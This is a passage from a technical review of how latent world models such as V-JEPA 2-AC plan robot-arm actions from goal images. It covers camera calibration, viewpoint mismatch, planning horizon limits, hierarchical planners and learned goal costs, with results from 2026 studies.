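Gripping a cup by its rim requires more precision. If a finger is 3 cm from its target and the planner tries to close the gap in one movement, a rotation error of 20 degrees leaves the finger about 1 cm off, and an error of 45 degrees leaves it 2.3 cm off. The finger may then come down outside the cup or knock it over, and the next action has to deal with a new scene instead of a small remaining error. Detours also use up actions, and the pick-and-place schedule has only four for its first subgoal. Rotation errors may therefore be one reason the robot grasped the cup less reliably than it reached a position,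 but the trials don't separate them from other causes, such as poor control of the gripper's opening.

### Calibration with random movements

Since most of the error is a rotation, Assran and colleagues suggest measuring it once and correcting for it. After someone sets up the camera, the robot makes random movements. A program infers each movement from the pictures, compares it with the one the arm made, and fits a rotation as in the experiment. If the inferred movements point 20 degrees clockwise of the real ones, the program turns every planned action 20 degrees counterclockwise before sending it to the arm. The procedure needs no labels or further training of the network. The researchers did not use it in their own robot trials, so they have no results on how much it would help.

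Correcting only the rotation would leave some error, because with a condition number of 1.5, the remaining stretch can still turn some movements by up to 12 degrees. Applying the whole fitted matrix should remove most of this error. Vertical movements would need a three-dimensional fit, and someone would have to repeat the calibration whenever the camera moved. At 16 seconds per search, inferring 200 movements takes 53 minutes, although far fewer would probably be enough to estimate a single angle.

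Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, tested a related correction called ACTUS. It deals with robots that carry out commands wrongly, for example by turning every movement by some angle or making it too short. ACTUS leaves the world model unchanged and compares each predicted embedding with the embedding of the picture that follows. It also calculates how the prediction would have changed if the robot had rotated or rescaled its commands, and combines the two in a score:

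$$s_t = J_t^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} r_t$$

The vector $r_t$ is the difference between the observed and predicted embeddings. Each column of $J_t$ is the change in the prediction that one kind of distortion would cause, and $\Sigma_t$ describes the model's usual errors, which the researchers estimate from normal runs. The score is large only if the prediction error resembles the effect of a distortion, so it filters out most of the predictor's ordinary errors. Once the evidence passes a threshold, ACTUS estimates the distortion and applies the opposite change to every later action.

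The researchers tested ACTUS with LeWM and DINO-WM in simulation under random distortions, including rotations of up to 45 degrees and movements scaled to 50–125% of their intended length.

| World model and task | Normal commands | Distorted commands | Distorted, with ACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, Push-T | 87.3% | 65.0% | 86.2% |
| LeWM, OGBench-Cube | 52.0% | 37.8% | 43.2% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 78.0% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
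| DINO-WM, OGBench-Cube | 50.0% | 35.9% | 42.9% |

ACTUS recovered most of the lost success on Push-T, but less than half with LeWM on the cube task. Giving the planner the true distortion from the start raised LeWM's success rate on that task to only 46.7%, partly because the simulator limits the size of commands, which blocks some corrections. Five methods that adjust network weights or add small trained modules during use gained at most 2.3 percentage points on Push-T. The researchers suggest that these methods fit too many parameters to too few observations, whereas ACTUS estimates only four numbers on Push-T and six on the cube task.

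ACTUS also worked on a real SO-101, a small robot arm. The researchers turned its base joint by 10 degrees without the joint sensors registering it. ACTUS used the wrist camera's images to estimate the offset at 10.1 degrees. Correcting for it reduced the median reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the arm's normal variation between repeated movements.

In images from a fixed camera, turning the arm at its base looks much like moving the camera around the arm, so the result is encouraging for calibrating V-JEPA 2-AC, although it does not test this. Moving a camera also changes the background and the perspective, which could cause prediction errors that ACTUS would incorrectly treat as a distortion. ACTUS needs recordings of normal operation for comparison. Li and colleagues trained the SO-101's world models on that arm's own data, but a V-JEPA 2-AC user in a new laboratory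 has no such recordings. The simulations in the table mostly pooled evidence from 50 episodes at a time, but one simulated robot running episodes in sequence on the cube task reached 86% of the possible gain within 16 episodes.

### Goal images from another position

A second problem, which calibration does not fix, arises if the operator photographs the goal from a different position than the robot's camera. The latent distance compares the two images patch by patch. When the viewpoints differ, the table, the arm and the cup all appear in different patches, so the distance remains high even when the task is done.

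*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) provides a useful notation for this. A camera image is $o = h(s, c)$, where $s$ is the physical state of the scene and robot and $c$ describes the camera. Suppose the operator photographs the goal state $s_g$ with camera settings $c_0$, and the robot later films with settings $c_1$. When the scene reaches exactly the right state, V-JEPA 2-AC's latent distance is

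$$\big\| E(h(s_g, c_1)) - E(h(s_g, c_0)) \big\|_1$$

Moving the arm doesn't change $c_1$, so the robot can't remove the cause of this difference. The mismatch can change how the search ranks candidates, which it would not do if it added the same amount to every candidate's distance. The gripper can lower the distance by moving to the patches it occupies in the goal photograph, but from the new camera position those patches show a different place on the table. If the 16 patches across the picture cover one metre of table, a shift of one patch is about 6 cm. The planner would then tend to stop the gripper about 6 cm from its target, even with a perfect predictor.

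This argument rests on geometry and on how the planner computes its score, and the 6 cm is only an illustration. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* supports the premise that moving the camera changes the future image but not the correct action in base coordinates, but it studies a model that outputs actions, not a planner that measures distance to a goal image. Assran and colleagues kept the camera in one place throughout, and Zholus and colleagues recorded RoboJEPA's goal images on the robot itself. Neither set of trials measures how much a mismatch in camera position would lower success. Until someone measures this, it is sensible to take a new goal photograph whenever the camera has moved.

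An encoder that gave a scene the same embedding from every viewpoint would solve this problem. It would have to represent where objects are in the room instead of where they appear in the image. The encoders in V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM were not trained to do this.

### Telling the model where the camera is

RoboJEPA gives its predictor a rough label for each camera view: left, right, wrist, front, back, head or top. The predictor learns a short vector for each label and uses it in the attention calculation of every layer. In the model with 1 billion parameters, these vectors add up to only 35,840 numbers. The labels let the predictor distinguish left views from right ones. Combining those views had made V-JEPA 2-AC, which had no such information, perform worse.

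A label is much less precise than a position, though. Cameras at 35 and 85 degrees would both count as "left", so the labels alone can't correct the rotation error that Assran and colleagues measured along that arc. RoboJEPA's much more varied recordings may help reduce this error, but its real-robot trials used only one camera arrangement, so they don't show whether the recordings do.

*Slot-JEPA* (2026) uses each camera's exact pose. Before making a prediction, it converts the candidate action from the robot's coordinates into the camera's. For a change in the gripper's position, the conversion is a rotation:

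$$a_{\text{camera}} = R\, a_{\text{base}}$$

The matrix $R$ depends on the camera's rotation relative to the robot's base. After the conversion, the action describes a movement left, right or away from the camera, so the predictor no longer has to infer the camera's angle. The search first uses the fixed cameras to find the overall direction, then refines the action with the wrist camera. In every camera view, Slot-JEPA's predicted distances to the goal agreed better with the distances observed after each action than the other models' predictions did. Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, however, Slot-JEPA requires users to calibrate the cameras.

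Two video models represent the planned movement as images. *ViewDreamer* (2026) draws the gripper's future poses into each camera's view (one head camera and two wrist cameras in its robot simulations) and uses the calibration only for these drawings. *World Action Planner* (2026) supplies images of the robot's future pose, combining outside and wrist views so that the model can infer each joint's position in three dimensions. The model then doesn't have to work out where the arm will appear, only how the rest of the scene will respond. Both systems generate video, which can make planning slow, but a latent predictor could in principle take the same drawings as input.

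Research on robot policies, which output actions directly without a search, suggests two other approaches. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) argues for giving a policy the camera's geometry where it is known, because training is harder and less efficient when the policy must infer the geometry while learning a task. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) proposes a policy that needs no calibration. One part of the network outputs an action in the camera's coordinates, another estimates the camera's pose relative to the robot's base, and a fixed calculation combines the two. A similar estimate could supply the matrix $R$ for a planner, although it too would be harder to make when the base is out of view.

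A policy should output the same base-frame action wherever the camera stands, so researchers can train it to be invariant to viewpoint. This solution does not carry over to planners that predict camera images or their embeddings, because the correct prediction changes with the viewpoint.

A wrist camera avoids much of the difficulty. It is rigidly attached to the gripper, so the gripper's orientation, which V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor already receives, determines the camera's. A predictor trained on wrist views could therefore infer the camera's angle even when the robot's base is out of view. The goal image is also less of a problem, because the camera returns to the goal viewpoint when the gripper returns to its goal pose. But a wrist camera may not show the object or its destination when the gripper is far away, so it works better alongside a fixed camera than in place of one.

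## How far ahead the planners can work

V-JEPA 2-AC scores each candidate action by predicting only one step ahead. If it could plan reliably over dozens of actions, a person could give it one photograph of the finished task instead of choosing subgoals. Assran and colleagues name three obstacles to planning further ahead: prediction errors accumulate over a rollout, the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with length, and some tasks require the robot to move away from the goal before reaching it.

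### Errors, search and detours

Each prediction in a rollout adds a new error and may enlarge the errors already in its input. If every step adds one unit of error and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the total is about 6 units after five steps and 57 after twenty.

The search space grows even faster. If a robot had only ten possible actions at each step, there would be 100,000 sequences of five actions and $10^{18}$ sequences of 18 actions, the length of V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place runs. The cross-entropy method samples only a tiny share of these sequences, so it may never draw a good one.

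Detours cause trouble even if the predictions are perfect and the search is thorough. Suppose the goal image shows a gripper holding a cup by the rim, with one finger inside the cup. That finger is now at the right height but 4 cm too far left, outside the cup. It has to rise 6 cm, move 4 cm right and come down again. The table uses distance in centimetres as a stand-in for latent distance.

| Stage of the detour | Distance from the goal position |
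|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 cm |
| After rising | 7.2 cm |
| After moving right | 6.0 cm |
| After coming down | 0 cm |

With a rollout horizon of one, the planner does not select the upward movement because it raises the distance from 4.0 to 7.2 cm. It selects a move to the right instead, which pushes the cup away. A horizon of two doesn't help because the detour still scores worse than staying put. The planner has to simulate all three movements to predict that the detour leads to the goal.

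*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) followed the V-JEPA 2-AC recipe on a real Franka arm but gave the planner only the final goal image for pick-and-place, without subgoals. The planner failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. It did solve two of seven drawer tasks, which needed only a straight push or pull. The 100 failures are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the researchers repeated each arrangement of objects five times, mostly with the same outcome. RoboJEPA's largest model scored 27% at pick-and-place from a single goal image, with a five-step rollout and looser scoring, so planning without subgoals doesn't always fail completely.

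### Measuring the plannable range

The three obstacles call for different remedies, so it is useful to know which one stops the planner first. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tried to separate them in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*. They trained predictors on five frozen encoders and tested them on sixteen tasks from Meta-World, the collection of simulated robot-arm tasks that Terver and colleagues had also used. The tasks included opening a door, pushing an object and assembling two parts. The predictors learned from thirteen of the tasks, and the other three were new to them.

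Their main test doesn't let the planner control the arm. It starts from a moment in a successful expert demonstration and takes the expert's next five control steps, each of which consists of two simulator actions. It then adds 100 random action sequences of the same length. The world model imagines the result of every sequence and scores it against a later frame of the demonstration:

$$J(\mathbf{a}) = \min_{1 \le k \le K} \left[ 1 - \cos\!\big(\hat z_{t+k}(\mathbf{a}),\, z_{t+L}\big) \right]$$

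Here $\mathbf{a}$ is an action sequence, $K$ is the rollout horizon and $L$ is the target distance in control steps. $\hat z_{t+k}(\mathbf{a})$ is the predicted embedding after $k$ steps, and $z_{t+L}$ is the embedding of the target frame. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a low score means a close match. This formula uses the rollout step that best matches the target, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC scores only the end of the rollout.

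The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert's:

$$q_L = \frac{100}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{ J(\mathbf{a}_i) < J(\mathbf{a}_{\text{expert}}) \}, \qquad M = 100$$

The term in the sum is 1 if random sequence $\mathbf{a}_i$ beats the expert's sequence and 0 otherwise. A percentile of 0 means the expert's sequence beat every random one, and guessing would give 50. The plannable range is the largest tested target distance at which the average percentile is at most 10. Alrasheed and colleagues tested distances of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and measured the overall range on four tasks with doors and drawers.

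With five-step rollouts, the range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder. The expert took 16 to 53 steps to complete each of the sixteen tasks, typically about 33, so even the best encoder could guide the planner over only about 30% of a typical task. The range varied by task and reached 20 steps, the largest distance tested, on six of them. The threshold of 10 is a matter of choice, but raising it to 20 or lowering it to 5 never gave an overall range above 20 steps.

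The range was also useful for predicting success. Alrasheed and colleagues predicted a success rate of at least 95% on each of eight further tasks if its range was above zero, and at most 30% if it was zero. They were right about seven.

### How the encoders compared

Besides V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2, the researchers tested VideoMAEv2, which learned by reconstructing the pixels of hidden parts of videos, and VideoPrism, which learned by matching videos with written descriptions.

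The expert's actions easily beat random ones if the rollout is long enough to reach the target. With 20-step rollouts and targets 20 steps away, all five encoders ranked the expert almost perfectly. The researchers therefore ran a harder test that compared the expert's actions with slightly altered copies of them. In both columns of percentiles and ranges below, the predictor and planner are the same for every encoder.

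| Encoder | Plannable range with five-step rollouts | Expert percentile against altered expert actions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 10 steps | 13.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 5 steps | 20.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 5 steps | 28.9 |
| DINOv2 | 10 steps | 33.7 |
| VideoPrism | 5 steps | 35.4 |

V-JEPA 2.1 was the most consistent encoder. DINOv2 did well when the alternatives were random actions but fell to fourth place when they resembled the expert's actions, so it seems better at identifying roughly the right movement than at choosing between similar ones. The differences in range may be smaller than they look, because the researchers tested no distance between five and ten steps.

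Alrasheed and colleagues used the 300-million-parameter versions of these encoders and compressed their outputs before training the predictor. For most encoders, they controlled the arm with a grid of only 4 by 4 cells, while V-JEPA 2-AC uses 16 by 16 patches. A grid this coarse could hide differences that matter for precise grasping. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single training run.

### The same test on real recordings

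To see whether the pattern holds outside a simulator, Alrasheed and colleagues repeated the ranking test on 2,958 recordings from BridgeData V2, a public collection made with WidowX robot arms. Their own predictors had ranges of zero to five recorded steps, which is at most one second at five frames per second.

They also tested the released V-JEPA 2-AC on 100 of these recordings, with five-step rollouts and no further training. It favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step away, but its ranking was close to chance when the target was ten steps (two seconds) away.

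This is the only direct measurement of V-JEPA 2-AC's range, and it may understate what the model can do on a Franka arm. The predictor was trained only on Franka recordings, so the WidowX arm, its surroundings and the cameras were unfamiliar. An unfamiliar camera position can make the predictor confuse directions. BridgeData also has no success labels, so some of the recorded actions may have been poor and a good planner should reject them. The test used stored recordings and didn't involve controlling a robot.

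V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place trials suggest that the range is not a hard limit. The planner predicted only one action at a time while working toward subgoals up to ten actions away, and it succeeded in most trials. Carrying a cup across a table needs few detours, so a short rollout can find the right direction without getting close to the target.

### What extends the range

Alrasheed and colleagues made the predictor 81 times larger, increasing it from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters. The larger models predicted embeddings more accurately, but the range with five-step rollouts stayed at ten steps. Measuring only prediction error would have wrongly suggested that planning had improved.

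Training the predictor on longer rollouts extended the planning range with V-JEPA 2.1 but not with VideoMAEv2. With V-JEPA 2.1, the range was five steps after training on single-step predictions and ten steps after training on five-step rollouts. Training on ten- or twenty-step rollouts did not extend it further.

Planning further ahead made a much larger difference. The table gives expert percentiles for the V-JEPA 2.1 predictor trained on five-step rollouts.

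| Rollout horizon in planning | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With a 20-step rollout, the expert's actions ranked above all 100 random sequences every time, even though the predictor was trained on rollouts of at most five steps. Errors built up over the rollout, but never enough to put a random sequence ahead of the expert's actions. The plannable range here is at least 20 steps, the longest distance tested.

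Short rollouts fail at long distances because the candidates' scores become too similar. On one task, the best candidate scored 40% better than the average when the target was five steps away, but only 3% better when it was twenty steps away. Five steps of movement hardly change the distance to a target that far away, so small errors can decide the ranking.

Sometimes the ranking was worse than random. On the drawer-closing task, with a target 20 steps away, about 75% of random sequences ranked above the expert's when the planner used a five-step rollout, but none did when it used a 20-step rollout. This would happen if the expert began with a detour, moving away from the target before approaching it.

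### Why a perfect predictor also fails

The ranking tests still use a learned predictor, so its errors might explain part of the failure. To rule this out, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which gives perfect predictions. For each candidate, the program saved the exact state of the scene, carried out the actions, recorded the result and restored the saved state.

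The control also removed the encoder. The planner scored each candidate by the true distance between the simulated and target states, using the hand's position, the gripper's opening and the object's position, so no embedding could leave out or distort any of these.

The planner predicted only five steps ahead, even when the target was twenty steps away. Across the sixteen tasks, it succeeded in 92% of episodes with targets five steps away and 41% with targets twenty steps away. It succeeded only with the nearer target in 165 episodes, and only with the farther target in none.

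Prediction error can't explain this drop, because the simulator makes none. The remaining explanation is that the planner predicts far too few steps to reach the target, yet scores each plan by how close to the target it ends. If the arm has to reach around a handle before pulling, the correct first five steps may end further from the target state than a useless movement does. A more accurate predictor would predict this larger distance more accurately, and the planner would still reject the correct steps.

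The other possible cause of failure is that the search is too small. The researchers tested this with the learned world model on three tasks where planning had failed. The normal search and a search with ten times as many candidates both had no successes in 60 episodes.

Prediction and encoding errors lower the success rate mainly when targets are near. With targets five steps away, the learned world model succeeded in 76% of episodes, 16 points fewer than the simulator. At twenty steps, the learned model reached 40% and the simulator 41%. Better predictions would therefore help with near targets but do little for distant ones as long as the rollout stays short.

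Accuracy matters again once the rollout is long enough. On eight of the tasks, with targets twenty steps away, lengthening the rollout from five to twenty steps raised success from 4% to 55% with the simulator, but only from 17% to 37% with the learned model. Accumulated prediction errors probably explain part of the difference, but the two planners also used different scores, which may be why the learned model did better with the short rollout.

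The control therefore shows that a short rollout and a closeness score are enough to make planning fail. It does not test how well latent distance would work with perfect predictions. Testing that would require rendering the simulator's outcomes as images, encoding them and scoring their embeddings.

### Completing whole tasks

Ranking an expert's actions is easier than finishing a task, because each test starts from a state the expert has already reached. Alrasheed and colleagues then used the V-JEPA 2.1 planner to control the simulated arm for 20 episodes of each of the sixteen tasks. Some versions received only the first image and relied on the model's predictions after that. The others used model predictive control (MPC), taking a new image after every control step.

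| Rollout horizon | Target | New pictures | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Final goal image | No | 23% |
| 30 steps, six times the computation | Final goal image | No | 36% |
| 5 steps | Final goal image | Yes | 30% |
| 30 steps, equal computation | Final goal image | Yes | 47% |
| 30 steps, six times the computation | Final goal image | Yes | 52% |
| 5 steps | Expert subgoals five steps ahead | Yes | 76% |

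New pictures added only 7 percentage points with a five-step rollout but 16 with a thirty-step one. They correct the planner's estimate of where the arm and objects are, but they don't provide a direction to move in. The planner has to get that from a rollout that reaches the goal or from a nearby subgoal.

The 47% result weakens the argument from search growth. Each control step in these tasks has eight numbers, so a thirty-step plan has 240. To keep the computation equal, the researchers cut the number of candidates per round from 100 to 17, and success still rose from 30% to 47%. The planner also reused most of its previous plan at each step, so it didn't have to find all 240 numbers again. The cuts did lower success, since the planner with 100 candidates reached 52%.

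These figures depend on a favourable goal image, the last frame of an expert's run from the same starting arrangement, which showed every object in the right place. When the final frame came from a different arrangement, success was 25% with the short rollout and 32% with the long one. The longer rollout raised success on seven tasks but lowered it on five, perhaps because it made the planner better at matching an image with objects in the wrong places.

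### Subgoals, with and without an expert

The best result in the table, 76%, needed a complete expert demonstration of the same episode. At every step, the program found the demonstration frame most similar to the current one and set the frame five steps later as the subgoal. The planner still needed a trained world model, because in an earlier, smaller comparison an untrained predictor with the same subgoals succeeded in fewer than 1% of episodes. But anyone with such a demonstration in a simulator could replay its actions instead. The experiment measures how well the planner can follow nearby subgoals but does not address where they should come from.

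A hierarchical planner produces its own subgoals. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* adds a second, high-level predictor that takes much larger steps than the first. It learns from recordings up to four seconds long, using the first frame, the last frame and a randomly chosen one in between. A small network compresses all the robot's actions between two of these frames into a "macro-action" of four numbers. The high-level predictor takes a frame's embedding and a macro-action and predicts the embedding of the next of the three frames.

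Planning then happens in two stages:

$$l^{*}_{1:H} = \underset{l_{1:H}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \left\| z_g - F^{(2)}(l_{1:H};\, z_1) \right\|_1, \qquad \tilde z_1 = F^{(2)}(l^{*}_1;\, z_1)$$

$$a^{*}_{1:h} = \underset{a_{1:h}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \left\| \tilde z_1 - F^{(1)}(a_{1:h};\, z_1) \right\|_1$$

$F^{(2)}$ is the high-level predictor and $F^{(1)}$ is the ordinary one. The planner first searches for $H$ macro-actions $l$ that lead from the current embedding $z_1$ to the goal embedding $z_g$. The predicted result of the first macro-action, $\tilde z_1$, becomes the subgoal. A second search finds $h$ ordinary actions $a$ that lead to this subgoal. The robot carries out the first of these actions, then both searches start again. The planner doesn't need an image of the subgoal because both predictors use the same embeddings.

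This design addresses all three obstacles that Assran and colleagues named. A macro-action can contain an entire detour, so the planner doesn't have to accept a worse score halfway through. The high-level search chooses only four numbers per step. With fewer predictions, fewer errors accumulate. To predict two seconds ahead on Droid recordings, the ordinary predictor needed up to 16 steps and the high-level one only one. The ordinary predictor was more accurate up to about one second, and the high-level one beyond about 1.5 seconds.

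The compressed description of a movement has to preserve the detour. The researchers also tried describing each stretch of movement by the gripper's net change in position, and the resulting plans were less similar to an expert's. If the gripper rises 6 cm and comes down 6 cm, its net vertical change is zero, so the description doesn't show that it went over the rim.

On the real Franka arm, the hierarchical planner received only the final goal image. The π models in the table received written instructions instead.

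| System | Pick and place cup | Pick and place box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC without hierarchy | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with hierarchy | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| π0-FAST | 52% | 18% | not tested |
| π0.5 | 68% | 36% | not tested |

Both V-JEPA 2-AC versions used the same data and low-level architecture, so the hierarchy probably explains the gain. The results also come close to the 80% and 65% that Assran and colleagues reached with human-chosen subgoals, though the trials differed in objects, arrangements and training data. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth. The researchers suspect that the coarse subgoals lose details the low-level planner needs for precise movements.

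The same approach helped DINO-WM on Push-T, the block-pushing task. The original 2024 tests used goals at most 25 simulator steps away.

| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| DINO-WM with hierarchy | 89% | 78% | 61% |

Hierarchy made little difference for near goals but more than tripled success at 75 steps. Larger predictors without hierarchy did not match this improvement, which agrees with Alrasheed and colleagues' finding on predictor size. Even with hierarchy, success still fell with distance.

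*H-JEPA* (2026) takes the idea further by giving each level its own embeddings. The higher levels drop fast details that are unpredictable over a long horizon and keep slower, more predictable features. According to the paper, this beats planning without a hierarchy and needs less computation. It also improved plans for Droid recordings, but the researchers haven't yet used it to control a physical robot. Hierarchy also brings a new risk. Li and colleagues, who built WARP-JEPA on top of it, point out that a failed search at one level produces a bad subgoal that can misdirect every level below.

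These hierarchical planners need no demonstration of the specific task, but they do need recordings of a robot acting purposefully, because a high-level predictor trained on aimless movements would have few useful detours to learn from. The real-robot version used about 130 hours of unlabelled recordings, roughly twice as much as the original V-JEPA 2-AC used.

### Costs that measure progress

Another approach keeps the short rollout and changes the score. In the finger-and-cup example, the distance rose from 4.0 to 7.2 cm before it fell. A score that counted the remaining movements would drop by one with each movement, from three to zero, so even a planner with a horizon of one would follow the detour.

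*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the encoder so that the straight-line distance between the embeddings of a state and a goal approximates the number of steps needed to reach the goal. It borrows the value function from reinforcement learning, which estimates the total future reward from a given state. If the robot loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal, the value is minus the number of steps still needed. One of the method's simpler variants trains on pairs of frames from recorded trajectories and pushes the distance between successive frames toward 1.

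The straight-line distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions, so it can't represent the number of movements needed each way when those numbers differ. For example, knocking over a cup takes one movement, but setting it upright again may take ten.

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) works on the shape of the path that a trajectory takes through the space of embeddings. If the path is strongly curved, two states can be close together in a straight line even though the robot needs many steps to get from one to the other. The method adds a penalty for changes of direction, which *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) writes as

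$$v_t = \frac{z_{t+1} - z_t}{\| z_{t+1} - z_t \|_2}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TS}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left( 1 - v_t^{\top} v_{t+1} \right)$$

The vector $v_t$ is the direction in which the embedding moves at time $t$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of time steps in the average. The penalty is zero if every step has the same direction as the one before. On a straight path with steps of equal length, the distance to the end is proportional to the number of steps left.

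Straightening consistently improved results on several two-dimensional goal-reaching tasks and made gradient-based planning easier. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* added the penalty to LeWorldModel, the small model that learns its encoder and predictor together, and found the clearest benefits on the cube task and in Two-Room. Neither the value-guided method nor straightening needs expert demonstrations, but both shape the embedding through training. To use them with a frozen encoder, researchers would have to train an extra layer on top of it.

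In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) used I-JEPA, a still-image relative of V-JEPA. They left the encoder and predictor unchanged and trained a small adapter network that transforms embeddings only when the planner calculates their distance to the goal. They tested it on DotWall, where a ball has to pass through a doorway between two rooms, and PointMaze, a U-shaped corridor. With the original embeddings of both I-JEPA and DINOv2, some positions just across a wall from the goal scored better than positions on the way to the door.

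The adapter learns from the planner's own attempts. At first, the ball starts close to the goal, where the ordinary latent distance usually works. If an attempt succeeds, its later frames should be closer to the goal than its earlier ones, and the training loss enforces this order:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{0,\; m + c_\theta(l, g) - c_\theta(e, g)\}$$

Here $e$ is an earlier frame, $l$ is a later one, and $c_\theta$ is the adapted distance to the goal $g$. The loss is zero when the later frame is closer to the goal than the earlier one by at least the margin $m$. The planner then uses the improved distance to start from further away, collects new attempts and trains the adapter again. Failed attempts are also useful for training, because frames that resemble a successful route rank above frames that don't.

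Changing the score raised success from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze, with 50 test cases each. In the 23 DotWall cases where a wall blocked the direct path, successes rose from 4 to 22. The predictor, search and rollout stayed the same, so the gain came from the score alone. This result complements the simulator experiment, which removed prediction errors and left the score unchanged.

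The method needs no expert, but it needs a way to detect whether an attempt succeeded and a way to start many attempts near the goal. DotWall took 6,121 attempts, although the ball's position has only two coordinates. Mylonas and Spyropoulos warn that the number of starting positions grows rapidly with more dimensions. A robot arm with several objects has many more dimensions, and someone would have to reset the objects after each attempt.

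In closed-loop arm tests on Meta-World, Alrasheed and colleagues found that ordinary cosine distance did at least as well as goal scores learned from demonstrations. Learned costs with a frozen encoder have therefore worked for getting around walls, but there is little evidence yet that they help with grasping and moving objects.

### Proposals from a trained policy

A robot policy trained on demonstrations has learned many useful detours, so it can generate plausible actions for the world model to evaluate. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this combination with π0, a vision-language-action model that they fine-tuned on 939 recorded episodes from Meta-World. At every control step, π0 generated eight action sequences. The V-JEPA 2.1 world model predicted the results of five steps of each, and the arm carried out the start of the sequence whose predicted results came closest to a subgoal.

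Success across the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and it didn't fall on any task. The largest gains were in assembly, from 5 to 15 of 20 episodes, and in turning a dial, from 10 to 19. On seven tasks where π0 had room to improve, using the learned world model gave 82% of the gain from using the real simulator in the same role. With an untrained predictor, success fell below that of π0 alone, so the improvement didn't come merely from having several proposals and a subgoal.

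The world model can only select from the actions that π0 generates. On four variants of familiar tasks, this selection raised the success rate from 25% to 49%. On four tasks with new objects or movements, the success rate rose only from 2.5% to 6.2%, because π0 rarely generated useful actions.

Of the remedies, this one depends most on demonstrations. π0 learned from them, and the subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode. π0 also received the object's position directly from the simulator. With the same kind of subgoals, the world model's own search succeeded 76% of the time without π0, compared with 77% for the combination. On the four variants of familiar tasks, the search alone reached 99% and the combination 49%. The combination's clearest advantage over the planner alone is that it scores only eight sequences at each step, while the ordinary search scores 300. It can also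 improve an existing policy, but nobody has shown that it works when the planner has only a final goal image.

Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, let a policy carry out whole skills, such as picking up a block and stacking it on another. The planner chooses a skill, the policy turns it into 256 control steps, and the world model makes a single prediction of the scene after the skill. A task with six skills needs only six predictions. In simulated block rearrangement, the version with hand-written skill labels and rules succeeded in more than 90% of tasks that required up to six skills. A version that learned its own codes for skills did equally well on single-skill tasks, but its success rate on tasks with two to five skills was only half to three quarters as high.

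All versions need demonstrations that someone has divided into complete skills. The world model also receives the exact positions of the blocks instead of camera images, so the experiments don't test what a frozen encoder would capture. Success declined beyond six skills because the search failed to find good sequences, even though each prediction covered an entire skill.

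## Which details of the goal image the planners miss

V-JEPA 2-AC usually matched the rough layout of the goal image but failed on small details. Its gripper ended within 4 cm of its reaching targets but missed the cup's rim when its movements were slightly off. It grasped the box, which needs a wide finger opening, in five of 20 trials.

A planner can miss a detail of the goal image for four reasons. The detail may be in the embedding but contribute little to the latent distance, or the encoder may not record it at all. A still image may not show it. The search may also be unable to produce the movement the detail requires. Each cause needs a different fix, and a single failed grasp can have several causes.

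### What the robot trials can tell

Assran and colleagues scored each trial as a success or failure of the whole task. Later tests of V-JEPA 2-AC also report success rates, or how well the model ranks actions. None of these evaluations separately measures details of the goal image such as the object's position, its orientation and the grip. Explanations for V-JEPA 2-AC's failures are therefore inferences from other experiments and from how the planner works.

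In RoboJEPA's trials, Zholus and colleagues scored progress separately from success. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached 53% progress but only 24% success at lifting an object, and 38% progress but 10% success at pick-and-place. Many episodes therefore made progress without succeeding, but the scores don't show which detail was wrong at the end.

*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of grasp failures, though for robots that don't plan toward goal images. It covers leading AI agents that controlled robots directly, across 12 benchmarks. Three in five grasp failures happened as the gripper closed, and one in five after it had captured the object. Most often the gripper pinched only a rim, tip or edge, or closed beside or above the object. The agents had chosen the right object and brought the gripper to it, but the gripper was slightly off in depth or to the side.

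These failures look much like V-JEPA 2-AC's, although the agents don't use latent distance. Precise grasping from camera images seems to be hard in general, so V-JEPA 2-AC's missed rims should not all be blamed on how it compares images.

### Details that count for little in the distance

A planner can remove most of the latent distance to a goal image without moving a small object into place. Suppose, for example, that the current view and the goal image differ in 44 of the 256 patches, 40 because of the arm and 4 because of the object, and that each of these patches adds one unit to the distance. If the arm moves into its goal pose without touching the object, the distance falls by 91%, from 44 to 4.

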